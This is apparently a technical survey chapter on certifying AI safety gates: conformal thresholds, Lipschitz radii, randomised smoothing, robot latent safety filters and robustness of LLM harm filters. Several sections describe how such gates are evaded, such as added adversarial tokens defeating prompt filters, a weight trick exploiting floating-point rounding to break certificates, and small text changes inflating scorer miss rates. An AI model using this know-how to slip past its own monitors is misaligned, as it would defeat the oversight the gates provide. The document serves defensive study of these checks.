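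In three other simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. If the distributions were Gaussian, even the best gate would allow only about 1.3% of safe changes at a 1% miss rate. But this measure compares only the average safe change with the average unsafe one. Suppose small changes are safe and large ones unsafe, whatever their direction. The two averages are then the same and the measured separation is zero, although a gate that checked the size of each change would make no mistakes.

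### When the scorer's input leaves out the danger

Robot experiments give clearer evidence about lost information because researchers can control what the scorer receives. Many robot gates take their input from an encoder, a neural network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a short list of numbers.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which compression makes a certificate impossible. Its state has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first. In one run the second coordinate stays at zero, and the system is safe forever. In another it starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, making the system increasingly unsafe. The first coordinate and the control commands are identical in both runs, so no scorer or monitor that works from them can tell the runs apart. Checking whether the system behaves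 as its model predicts doesn't help either, because the model predicts the first coordinate perfectly.

The only remedy is to change what the encoder keeps. A cautious certificate would be possible if the hidden coordinate could reduce safety only by a limited amount. Its margin would have to be as large as the fiber defect, which is Mootz and colleagues' term for the greatest fall in safety among states that the encoder can't distinguish.

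Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed the effect on a real robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Its safety filter succeeded in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 85% of trials with only the colour camera.

This was hard to see from ordinary accuracy. A simple classifier labelled 87.0% of the colour images and 96.9% of the infrared images correctly, but accuracy looked high because most images were safe. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this imbalance, was 62.6% for colour and 98.3% for infrared. Kim and colleagues also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, while infrared images remove 80%.

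A sensor can also reveal harm too late. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could detect a spill, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the actions that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model did this only once.

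### Three encoders with the same 2% bound

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions an encoder forces a gate to refuse. The method needs only logged actions, each labeled by whether it led to harm. It groups similar encoder outputs and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a harmful one.

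They prove that a gate that gives one decision per cell and allows no harmful action in the log must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. To allow no harmful action, the gate must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in that cell. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe actions, another contains 30 safe actions and one harmful one, and a third contains 20 safe and 40 harmful ones. The overlap is 50%, because 50 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a harmful one, and 30 of those 50 are in the cell with a single harmful action.

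Mootz and colleagues tested this on a simulated ball in a maze. A block sits in a random place, visible only in the camera images, and an action is harmful if the ball then touches the block or a wall. When the gate refuses an action, the ball brakes. They compared three encoders. One belongs to the planner that steers the ball, and its training used no safety labels. Another has the same design, but its training included the labels. The last is a separate network trained only to predict safety. Each gate used the same kind of classifier on its encoder's output, with a conformal threshold for a 2% miss rate:

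| | Planner's encoder | Planner's design plus safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Harmful actions missed, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful actions missed, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three gates missed about 2% of harmful actions, as intended, but the gate with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe ones. With the planner's encoder, the miss rate was 15.3% on actions that were harmful only because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most harmful actions in the data involved walls, and the gate could predict those from the ball's position and speed. An operator who checked only the 2% bound would not have noticed that the gate could not detect the block.

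To confirm this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was harmful in one scene and safe in the other. With the planner's encoder, the gate made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. With the separate encoder, it got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. The images showed the block, but the planner's encoder had discarded its position. A new encoder can recover such information, but not information that the camera never captured.

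The overlap is useful for comparing encoders, but it depends on how many cells the encoder outputs are divided into. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the separate one. It would be zero if every logged action had its own cell. The overlap also doesn't set a minimum for the share of safe actions that the gates in the table refuse, because their classifiers can separate actions within a cell and may miss 2% of harmful ones. One gate could therefore refuse only 30.2% of safe actions with an overlap of 96%.

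Some of the refusals came from imperfect learning. Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the full state, including the block's exact position. This state determines whether an action is harmful, so an ideal gate would refuse no safe actions at all, but the trained one had the following refusal rates:

| Limit on the miss rate | Full state | Planner's encoder | Separate safety encoder |
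|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 37.7% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 25.9% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The gate with the separate encoder did better than the gate with the full state at every limit shown. The encoder can't have contained more relevant information than the full state, so it presumably presented that information in a form that was easier to learn from. It made little difference at a 20% limit but a large difference at 0.2%, so we can't infer much about the effect of a strict limit from a comparison at a loose one.

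Mootz and colleagues also ran the planner without a gate and with each encoder's gate. The ball reached its goal in 72% of the 109 episodes where it could, both without a gate and with the separate encoder's gate, but in 39% with the gate that used the planner's encoder. Without a gate, 37% of all 150 episodes ended with the ball touching a wall. The separate encoder's gate cut this to 6%. The gate that used the planner's encoder cut it to 1%, partly because it stopped the ball so often.

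The 2% bound doesn't cover these runs. Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds using harmful actions from random movement, whereas the planner chooses actions that bring the ball closer to its goal. Its harmful proposals may therefore differ from the held-out ones, and the gate could miss more than 2% of them. The results also come from one simulated maze and one planner.

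## Smoothness and what one checked point says about its neighbours

A conformal threshold limits how often a gate misses harmful requests on average, but it gives no guarantee about any particular request. If a scorer is smooth, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores, an operator who has scored one input also knows roughly what scores nearby inputs would get.

The standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. For all inputs x and x′:

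|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

### From a margin to a radius

Let m be an input's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. The verdict can change only if the score moves by at least m, and an input at distance r can move it by at most L × r. The verdict therefore stays the same for every input closer than:

r = m/L

For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, an input that scores 0.9 has a margin of 0.4 and a radius of 0.2. The gate refuses every input within 0.2 of it, because none of them can score below 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. Establishing this takes one run of the scorer.

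As with *CAGE*, the guarantee is about verdicts, not harm. A scorer that gives every input a score of 0.1 is smooth, with L = 0 and an unlimited radius, but its gate allows every harmful request. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on smooth networks, therefore judges networks by certified accuracy. This is the share of test cases where the verdict is correct and certain not to change within a stated distance.

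Even if the verdict at the centre is correct, a neighbour may have a different true label. Suppose a safe request and a harmful one are a distance D apart. If a gate classifies both correctly, their radii can't add up to more than D, however good the scorer is, because the verdict has to change somewhere between them.

An operator can also use L to make a conformal threshold cover altered requests. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 keeps the miss rate at 2%, and L = 2. Changing a request by up to 0.05 lowers its score by at most 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the gate therefore misses at most 2% of harmful requests even if someone changes each of them by that much. The lower threshold also makes the gate refuse safe requests that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

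### Covering a region with a grid

To prove something about a whole region, the operator can check a grid of points close enough together that the areas they cover leave no gaps. Suppose the inputs fill a unit cube with d coordinates, L = 5, and every grid point has a margin just above 0.1. Each point covers everything within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of it. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the points can be 0.04 apart. That takes 25 points along each axis, or 25^d in total.

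For d = 2 this is 625 points, and for d = 6 it is about 244 million. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has internal vectors with 768 coordinates, and for d = 768 the number of points has 1,074 digits. With straight-line distance, the corners of each grid cell are further from its centre, so the points must be closer together, which raises the number to 1,296 for d = 2 and about 57 billion for d = 6.

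A smoother function needs fewer points. Halving L to 2.5 cuts the number from 244 million to about 4.8 million, but it still grows exponentially with d. Grids are therefore practical for systems described by a few numbers, such as a simple robot. They can prove such a system safe if the function checked on the grid measures safety directly, for example as the robot's distance from an obstacle. For images and text, certificates cover only the area around individual inputs.

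### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

L is the steepest slope of the score anywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews ways to bound L for neural networks. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist.

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer that computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights, stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases distances. For a network built from these layers, the bound is therefore the product of the spectral norms.

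This bound is often far too high, because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches as if they all acted in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so L = 1, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs of layers, L is still 1 but the bound is over a million, so the certificate remains valid but its radius is smaller than it could be by the same factor.

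A local bound limits the network's slope only within a neighbourhood of a given input. There, many ReLU units are certain to stay on or off, which makes the network partly linear and its slope easier to bound. (The section on neural certificates explains bound propagation, which works out which units can switch.) A certificate based on a local bound holds only inside that neighbourhood, even if m/L is larger than the neighbourhood's radius.

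Many scorers end with a sigmoid, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the radius depends on whether the operator measures the margin before or after it. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, although an earlier paper gave 1. A network with a constant of 8 before the sigmoid therefore has L = 2 after it, as in the example above. Before the sigmoid, a score of 0.9 corresponds to 2.2 and the threshold of 0.5 to 0, so the radius is 2.2/8 = 0.27 instead of 0.2. The gate is the same, but measuring before the sigmoid accounts for the sigmoid being flatter at scores away from 0.5.

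Another approach is to measure the slope at many sampled points and use the largest value found. This gives a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If the estimate is half the true constant, the claimed radius is twice what the proof supports. Random sampling works especially poorly when the score has many inputs. If a score is linear in 10,000 inputs, its slope in a random direction is typically about 1% of its steepest slope. Fitting a statistical distribution to the sampled slopes, as one method in the review does, improves the estimate but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

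The same problem can affect the spectral norms. Brau and colleagues explain that the usual method for computing them, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a radius that is too large. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches it from above.

Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this by adding a huge constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, so the network keeps its certificates, but in practice the rounding errors become large.

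Murray tested a network that classifies small photographs. For 370 test images, 7.9% of those certified, Murray found an altered image within the certified distance that changed the classification. The same search found no failures in networks without the trick. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and require a margin large enough to cover it too.

### Networks built to be smooth

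Developers can avoid loose bounds by building a network from layers that never increase distances. Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. The usual choice for W is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. Training with a penalty for departing from orthogonality makes W only approximately orthogonal, so it does not guarantee a constant of at most 1. Stricter methods compute W from a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or adjust W only in ways that keep it orthogonal.

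Training must also produce large margins, since a constant of 1 is useless if every score is close to the threshold. A large margin alone doesn't ensure that the verdict holds for nearby inputs. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified an image with a margin of 10.2, but its verdict changed at a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

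Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to two billion parameters and improved on earlier smooth networks in nearly every comparison. Their best results on three standard sets of photographs were as follows, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and straight-line distance:

| Test images | Correct on unaltered images | Certified distance | Correct and certified |
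|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for distance 1 | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

In the two ImageNet rows, accuracy on unaltered images is 16 percentage points lower at the larger radius. The radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image by 0.22, which is outside a radius of 0.14. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

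For a harm gate, the operator would have to split certified accuracy by label, because its promise covers only harmful cases. A bigger obstacle is that most chatbot gates use transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows, as the slope of x² does. These layers therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks.

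### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it needs no knowledge of the layers. It turns an existing gate into a new one in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.
2. Run the original gate on each noisy copy.
3. Return the more common verdict.

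If a noisy copy gets that verdict with probability p, the new gate's verdict stays the same within a radius of:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The formula follows from the Gaussian example in the previous section. The noisy copies of two inputs at distance r form two normal distributions whose means are r/σ standard deviations apart. If a verdict has probability p around one input, its probability around the other is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), whatever the original gate does. This bound stays above one half, so the verdict stays the same, as long as r is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Brau and colleagues describe the result as another case of m/L. Smoothing gives Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, and the margin is the distance between Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

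Nobody knows p exactly, so the operator estimates a lower bound from the noisy copies, using the Clopper–Pearson method from the section on coverage. Even if every copy gets the same verdict, the number of copies limits the radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies, all with the same verdict | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
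| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

At 10,000 copies per request, the million-request service would have to run its gate ten billion times a day. *LipNeXt* notes that this amount of computation has kept most published tests to 1,000 images or fewer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from approximating the effect of the noise with a formula.

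Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false at this confidence level. Hu and colleagues consider that too high for security-critical uses. An operator who already tolerates a 2% miss rate would need to raise that limit only to 2.1%. But an attacker who can try 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate, so the objection is stronger when retrying is easy.

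Smoothing also works badly if the original classifier was not trained on noisy inputs. In results that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* cites for CIFAR-10, one smoothing method had a certified accuracy of 69.8% with a classifier trained on noisy images and 10.2% with one trained on ordinary images, which is about as accurate as guessing among ten classes. (Both figures are for pixel changes that add up to at most 0.5.) More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to classify. The smoothed gate may make different mistakes from the original, so an operator has to measure its miss rate again.

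*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the leading methods for straight-line distance.

### A ball around a safe system

Scrivens applies the m/L rule to safety itself, as an alternative to the learned gates covered by the impossibility theorem in the previous section. The example is the same simulated robot, whose neural network may change its own parameters. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on a set of tested routes, and let L be the most that its path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. If the new parameters are within m/L of the tested ones, the path shifts by less than m, so the robot hits nothing on those routes. The gate accepts any change within this distance and needs no learned scorer. Each check takes 0.01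 milliseconds, while simulating the routes takes 410 milliseconds.

The difficulty is again L. Scrivens estimated it by trying random changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5, and also derived upper bounds mathematically:

| Parameters | Margin | Estimated L | Radius | Proven L | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 0.063 | 53.6 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.2 | 0.026 | 141 | 0.0021 |
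| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 0.035 | 1,849 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 0.024 | 6,533 | 0.00003 |

When the system reaches the edge of its ball, it can test its current parameters and start a new ball there. With 17,408 parameters, covering the estimated radius in steps as long as the proven radius would take almost 770 balls, each with its own full test.

Every random change that Scrivens tested inside the balls was safe, but this is weak evidence that the estimated constants are good enough, because random changes rarely point in the most dangerous direction. If the path shifted in proportion to the parameters, the largest effect among 200 random directions in 17,408 dimensions would be about 2% of the true maximum, and multiplying by 2.5 would raise it only to about 6%. Random tests inside the ball would be unlikely to reveal this underestimate. Changes that improve performance aren't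 random, however. In an experiment that used estimated constants and followed such changes for a simulated arm moving around obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes out of 400.

For language models, Scrivens has only estimates of the constants. In the GPT-2 test, 147,456 added parameters could change, and a change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. That has little to do with harm. The margin of 16.31 and the estimated L of 0.168 give a radius of 97, about 19 times the length of the parameter vector. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53 instead. All 50 random changes inside this smaller ball were safe, but they don't test the formula, which would have allowed changes 38 times as large. Of 100 changes outside the ball, eight were unsafe. If any of those eight was smaller than 97, the estimate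 of L was too low.

A run on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, used a set of adversarial prompts as its safety test. With ten prompts, the gate accepted 79% of training steps without a new test. With fifty, it accepted 75.5%, but the full test rejected 20 of the 49 changes it checked. The final model also failed the full test. The similar acceptance rates are better evidence of a problem than of Scrivens's conclusion that the method works with any safety test, because a valid radius depends on how quickly the tested quantity can change. If that quantity is the share of prompts passed, it changes in jumps and has no Lipschitz constant.

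Even with a proven constant, the guarantee covers only the tested routes. The robot experiments used at most 200 pairs of start and target positions, and a safe path for one pair doesn't imply a safe path for another. Testing a grid of pairs could in principle extend the guarantee to the rest, since each pair is described by four numbers between −10 and 10. With the earlier values of L = 5 and a margin of 0.1, the grid would need 500 points per axis, or 62.5 billion routes.

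### Distances for text and hidden representations

A radius is useful only if the distance matches the changes an operator worries about. For text, one option is to count the characters or words that someone inserts, deletes or replaces. Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds L for this distance. If each edit can change the score by at most 0.15, a margin of 0.4 protects the verdict against two edits.

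Edit distance is a poor measure of how much two texts differ in harm, though. "How do I detect a bomb?" becomes "How do I detonate a bomb?" with four character edits, so a gate that judges both correctly can certify a radius of at most three edits around either one. Translating the second question into French leaves it just as harmful but changes most of its characters, so the translation falls outside that radius. The next section discusses other sets of altered texts and the guarantees that text filters can offer for them.

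Another option is to measure distance between a language model's internal activations. If a linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation vector h and then applies a sigmoid, the exact distance from h to the threshold is the margin before the sigmoid divided by the length of w. Attention doesn't complicate this calculation, because it comes before the probe.

But users choose words, not activation vectors, and without a Lipschitz constant for the layers before the probe, there is no bound on how far a one-word change can move the vector. Inputs with nearby vectors can also differ in how harmful they are. In the maze experiment, the planner's encoder discarded the block's position, so the gate could receive similar vectors for scenes with different dangers.

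The radius also depends on the units. If a developer multiplies every activation by 10 and divides w by 10, every verdict stays the same but every radius becomes ten times larger. To interpret a radius, the operator needs to find out how far realistic changes move the vector, for example by measuring the effect of 1,000 paraphrases. But the operator could instead run the gate on those paraphrases, which would test the verdicts directly.

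A radius in activation space is more useful when the activations themselves are changed and the change has a known limit. For instance, an operator may store activations at lower precision to save memory. If this changes each of an activation vector's 768 numbers by at most 0.001, the vector moves by at most 0.028, and the probe's verdict cannot change for any input with a larger radius.

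## Adversarial robustness and altered inputs

A Lipschitz radius protects a verdict against small changes, but someone trying to get a harmful request past a gate can make large ones. An altered photograph has to look normal if a person might check it, but Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a chatbot user only has to fool the gate. The user can also add more text than the original request contained.

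### Perturbation sets

Robustness is always relative to a perturbation set. Let B(x) contain request x and every altered version of it that a claim of robustness covers. A gate is robust at a harmful request x if it refuses everything in B(x), and its miss rate under attack is:

P(at least one version in B(X) scores below t, given that X is harmful)

A gate that is robust at a harmful request x must refuse everything in the perturbation set B(x), so B(x) should include the changes attackers will make and exclude any that would make the request safe. These aims conflict for text because the size of a change, measured for example by edit distance, poorly predicts its effect on harm.

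The problem is easier for agents, where the scorer reads text about an action. Ray allows changes only to that text, so a harmful action stays harmful whatever the text says.

### Measured and certified robustness

Attacks give a lower bound on the miss rate under attack, and proofs give an upper bound. Suppose testers find a version that gets through for 30 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a proof shows that no version can get through for 920 of the 1,000. The miss rate on these requests is then between 3% and 8%. More testing can raise the lower figure but can't reduce the upper one. Without a proof, the upper figure is 100%, even if every attack so far has failed.

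One of Kumar and colleagues' filters caught every harmful prompt in its test set, but none of them after an automated search had added 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each prompt.

Tests on known attacks can be misleading too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the guard models had met the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the published percentages imply only about 144 of them. Even so, an operator who relied on the 91.0% figure would have badly overestimated how well the gate handles unfamiliar attacks.

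### Protecting only the harmful verdict

Most work on certified robustness protects every verdict, but a harm gate mainly needs to protect its refusals. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues give the example of a spammer, who tries to make spam look like ordinary email and never the reverse. Their certificate therefore applies only to inputs that the gate refuses, and guarantees that the gate also refuses everything within a radius r of such an input. A gate that refuses everything trivially meets this guarantee, just as it is trivially sound.

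Needing only one direction allows a different kind of proof. Pfrommer and colleagues build scorers that are convex functions of a set of features. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so its slope at x limits how fast the score can fall as the input moves away from x, but not how fast it can rise. If m is the margin at x, and the features are simply the inputs, the radius is:

r = m / (slope at x)

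For example, let the input be a single number, the score x² − 1 and the threshold 0. At x = 3 the margin is 8 and the slope is 6, so the radius is 1.33. The verdict changes at x = 1, a distance of 2, so the certificate is valid but its radius is smaller than it needs to be. The rule m/L from the previous section gives no radius because the slope of x² has no upper limit.

Convexity limits what the scorer can learn. If a convex scorer allows two sets of feature values, it must also allow every set of values on the straight line between them, including any harmful cases there. Pfrommer and colleagues tested their scorers on small images and malware files, not on text.

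Kumar and colleagues also certify only the harmful verdict, since users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful. That argument is weaker for agents, which read emails and web pages written by strangers. A stranger might want the gate to stop the agent from working, in which case the refusal rate needs protection as well.

### Checking every shortened version of a prompt

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, turns any text filter into a gate with a guarantee against added text. The simplest version covers up to r tokens added at the end:

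1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, repeating until r tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If someone has added up to r tokens to a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, the gate refuses the altered prompt too, whatever the added text is. Therefore:

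miss rate under attack ≤ the filter's miss rate on unaltered harmful prompts

The operator can measure the right-hand side without running any attacks or knowing how the filter works. Llama 2, a language model instructed to act as the filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. Both figures are also certified detection rates for these prompts with text added. For new prompts of the same kind, catching all 120 gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the miss rate at 95% confidence, so even this perfect result is slightly too weak to support a promise that the filter misses at most 2%.

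Added text can also sit in the middle of a prompt or be scattered through it. The same argument works if the gate removes every possible block or every possible combination of tokens, but the number of filter runs grows quickly. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives:

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter runs, up to 6 added tokens | Filter runs, up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
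| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues timed the DistilBERT version on a single GPU. Covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per test prompt, and covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. At those speeds, the million-request service would need about four GPUs for the first guarantee and 325 for the second.

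Each extra run can also wrongly flag a safe prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 0.1%, the gate would refuse 2% of safe prompts after 21 runs and 84% after 1,811. The measured refusal rates were much lower because a filter's errors on similar texts are not independent, and because DistilBERT's training included shortened safe prompts. With DistilBERT as the filter, the gate allowed over 98% of safe prompts when covering a block of 30 tokens.

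A gate that removes the last few tokens of a prompt and checks what remains cannot avoid refusing some harmless questions. For example, "How do I hack a website that I own?" begins with "How do I hack a website". If the filter flags the shorter question, the gate must refuse the longer one, because the longer one is in the shorter one's perturbation set.

Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants that skip most of the checks. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of prompts with up to 20 tokens added by an automated attack. The sample includes the original prompt only about 30% of the time, so the filter caught most of these prompts by flagging other versions. It is not guaranteed to flag those versions under a different attack, so this result is measured robustness and not a certificate.

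The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the harmful request itself. If someone paraphrases it, translates it or replaces one word, removing tokens can't recover the original. The certificate also doesn't cover texts with more than r added tokens. Covering every rewording has a theoretical limit as well, since Glukhov and colleagues (2023), whom Ray cites, show that no program can decide in general whether a text's meaning is forbidden.

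### Bounding the answers instead of the prompts

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put no limit on how an attacker writes the prompt. They bound the probability of particular answers, for a chatbot that should only discuss one subject. The chatbot has a certificate at level ε for a forbidden answer y if, for every possible prompt x:

P(the chatbot answers y, given x) ≤ ε

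Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject:

1. The chatbot writes an answer y of N tokens, to which it gave probability p(y | x).
2. The guide computes g(y), its own probability of writing the same text, without reading the prompt.
3. The gate releases the answer if p(y | x) ≤ 2^(cN) × g(y), where c is an allowance per token that the operator chooses.
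4. Otherwise the chatbot tries again, up to T attempts in all, and then declines to answer.

The gate never releases an answer whose probability is above the limit in step 3. Adding up the T attempts gives:

P(the system answers y, given x) ≤ T × 2^(cN) × g(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the bound. Take a 20-token answer with c = 5 and T = 1. If the answer is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in 1,000), the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the answer is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one quarter, the bound is 2⁶⁰, which is no restriction.

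Emde and colleagues tested VALID on a medical chatbot. To certify every answer in a collection of off-topic text at 10⁻⁵, the gate had to refuse 15% of proper medical answers.

VALID's weak point is its guide model, because it learns language from scratch from a narrow set of texts. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which instead starts from an existing language model and trains it on both permitted and off-topic answers. One variant, PRISM-GA, lowers the guide's probability for off-topic text, and another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier. On real conversations that were not in the guides' training data, VALID refused more than half of the permitted medical answers at every level where its bound was meaningful, while both PRISM variants could keep refusals below 20%.

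On a benchmark of medical questions, an answer counted only if it was correct and the gate would release it:

| Method | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's scores differ greatly between the two papers, probably because the operator has to set c for the off-topic text that is hardest to exclude. The score at a given ε therefore depends on which texts are in the collection. An off-topic answer outside the collection has its own bound, which may be much weaker than ε.

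A more serious limitation is that ε applies to each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second needs ε of about 10⁻⁹ to give a forbidden answer at most once a year. That is right for one exact text, but if the answer can be paraphrased in a million ways, the bound allows about 315,000 such answers a year.

Adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers doesn't help. In the 20-token example, the total is 2¹⁰⁰ times the guide's probability of writing forbidden text of that length. The total is below 1 only if the guide writes such text less than once in 10³⁰ answers, which no test could confirm. PRISM-BC lacks even this total, because a classifier's scores for different texts don't have to add up to 1.

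An on-topic answer can also be harmful. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write convincing explanations for wrong medical answers. Their classifier separated these from correct answers with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the better VALID guide. The guide also doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't detect when an otherwise harmless sentence is a bad answer to the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is fine as an answer about tax returns but not about how often to shower.

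### What an attack does to a conformal threshold

Ray shows how much of a conformal guarantee survives an attack. The attacker knows the scorer and the threshold, and may change the text the scorer reads by a limited amount, such as a fixed number of tokens. The robustness margin η is the largest rise in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. Suppose the operator wants at most a share d of episodes to be unsafe, and so limits the miss rate to d/H for each of H actions. Under attack, the miss rate per action is at most d/H + η, and adding up the H actions gives:

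P(unsafe episode) ≤ d + H × η

If d is 2% and η is 0.5 percentage points, the bound is 2.5% for a single decision but 12% for an episode of 20 actions.

The operator can restore the original promise by setting the threshold to meet a stricter per-action limit of d/H − η. This works only if η is smaller than d/H, which is 0.1 percentage points in the 20-action example. If η were 0.05 points, the limit per action would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the smallest usable sample would rise from 999 harmful actions to 1,999. The gate would also refuse more safe actions.

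The correction needs a proven upper bound on η, the largest rise in the miss rate at any threshold, but attacks provide only lower bounds. In Ray's experiment, one small change to the judged text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language models used as scorers. The results for the other three were too uncertain to show a rise. Ray measured this only at a threshold of 0.5 and warns that it doesn't settle whether a corrected threshold could work. But η is at least as large as the rise at 0.5, so if these estimates are roughly right, it is far above a 2% budget for those eight models. An operator would need to prove a smaller margin for one particular lower threshold.

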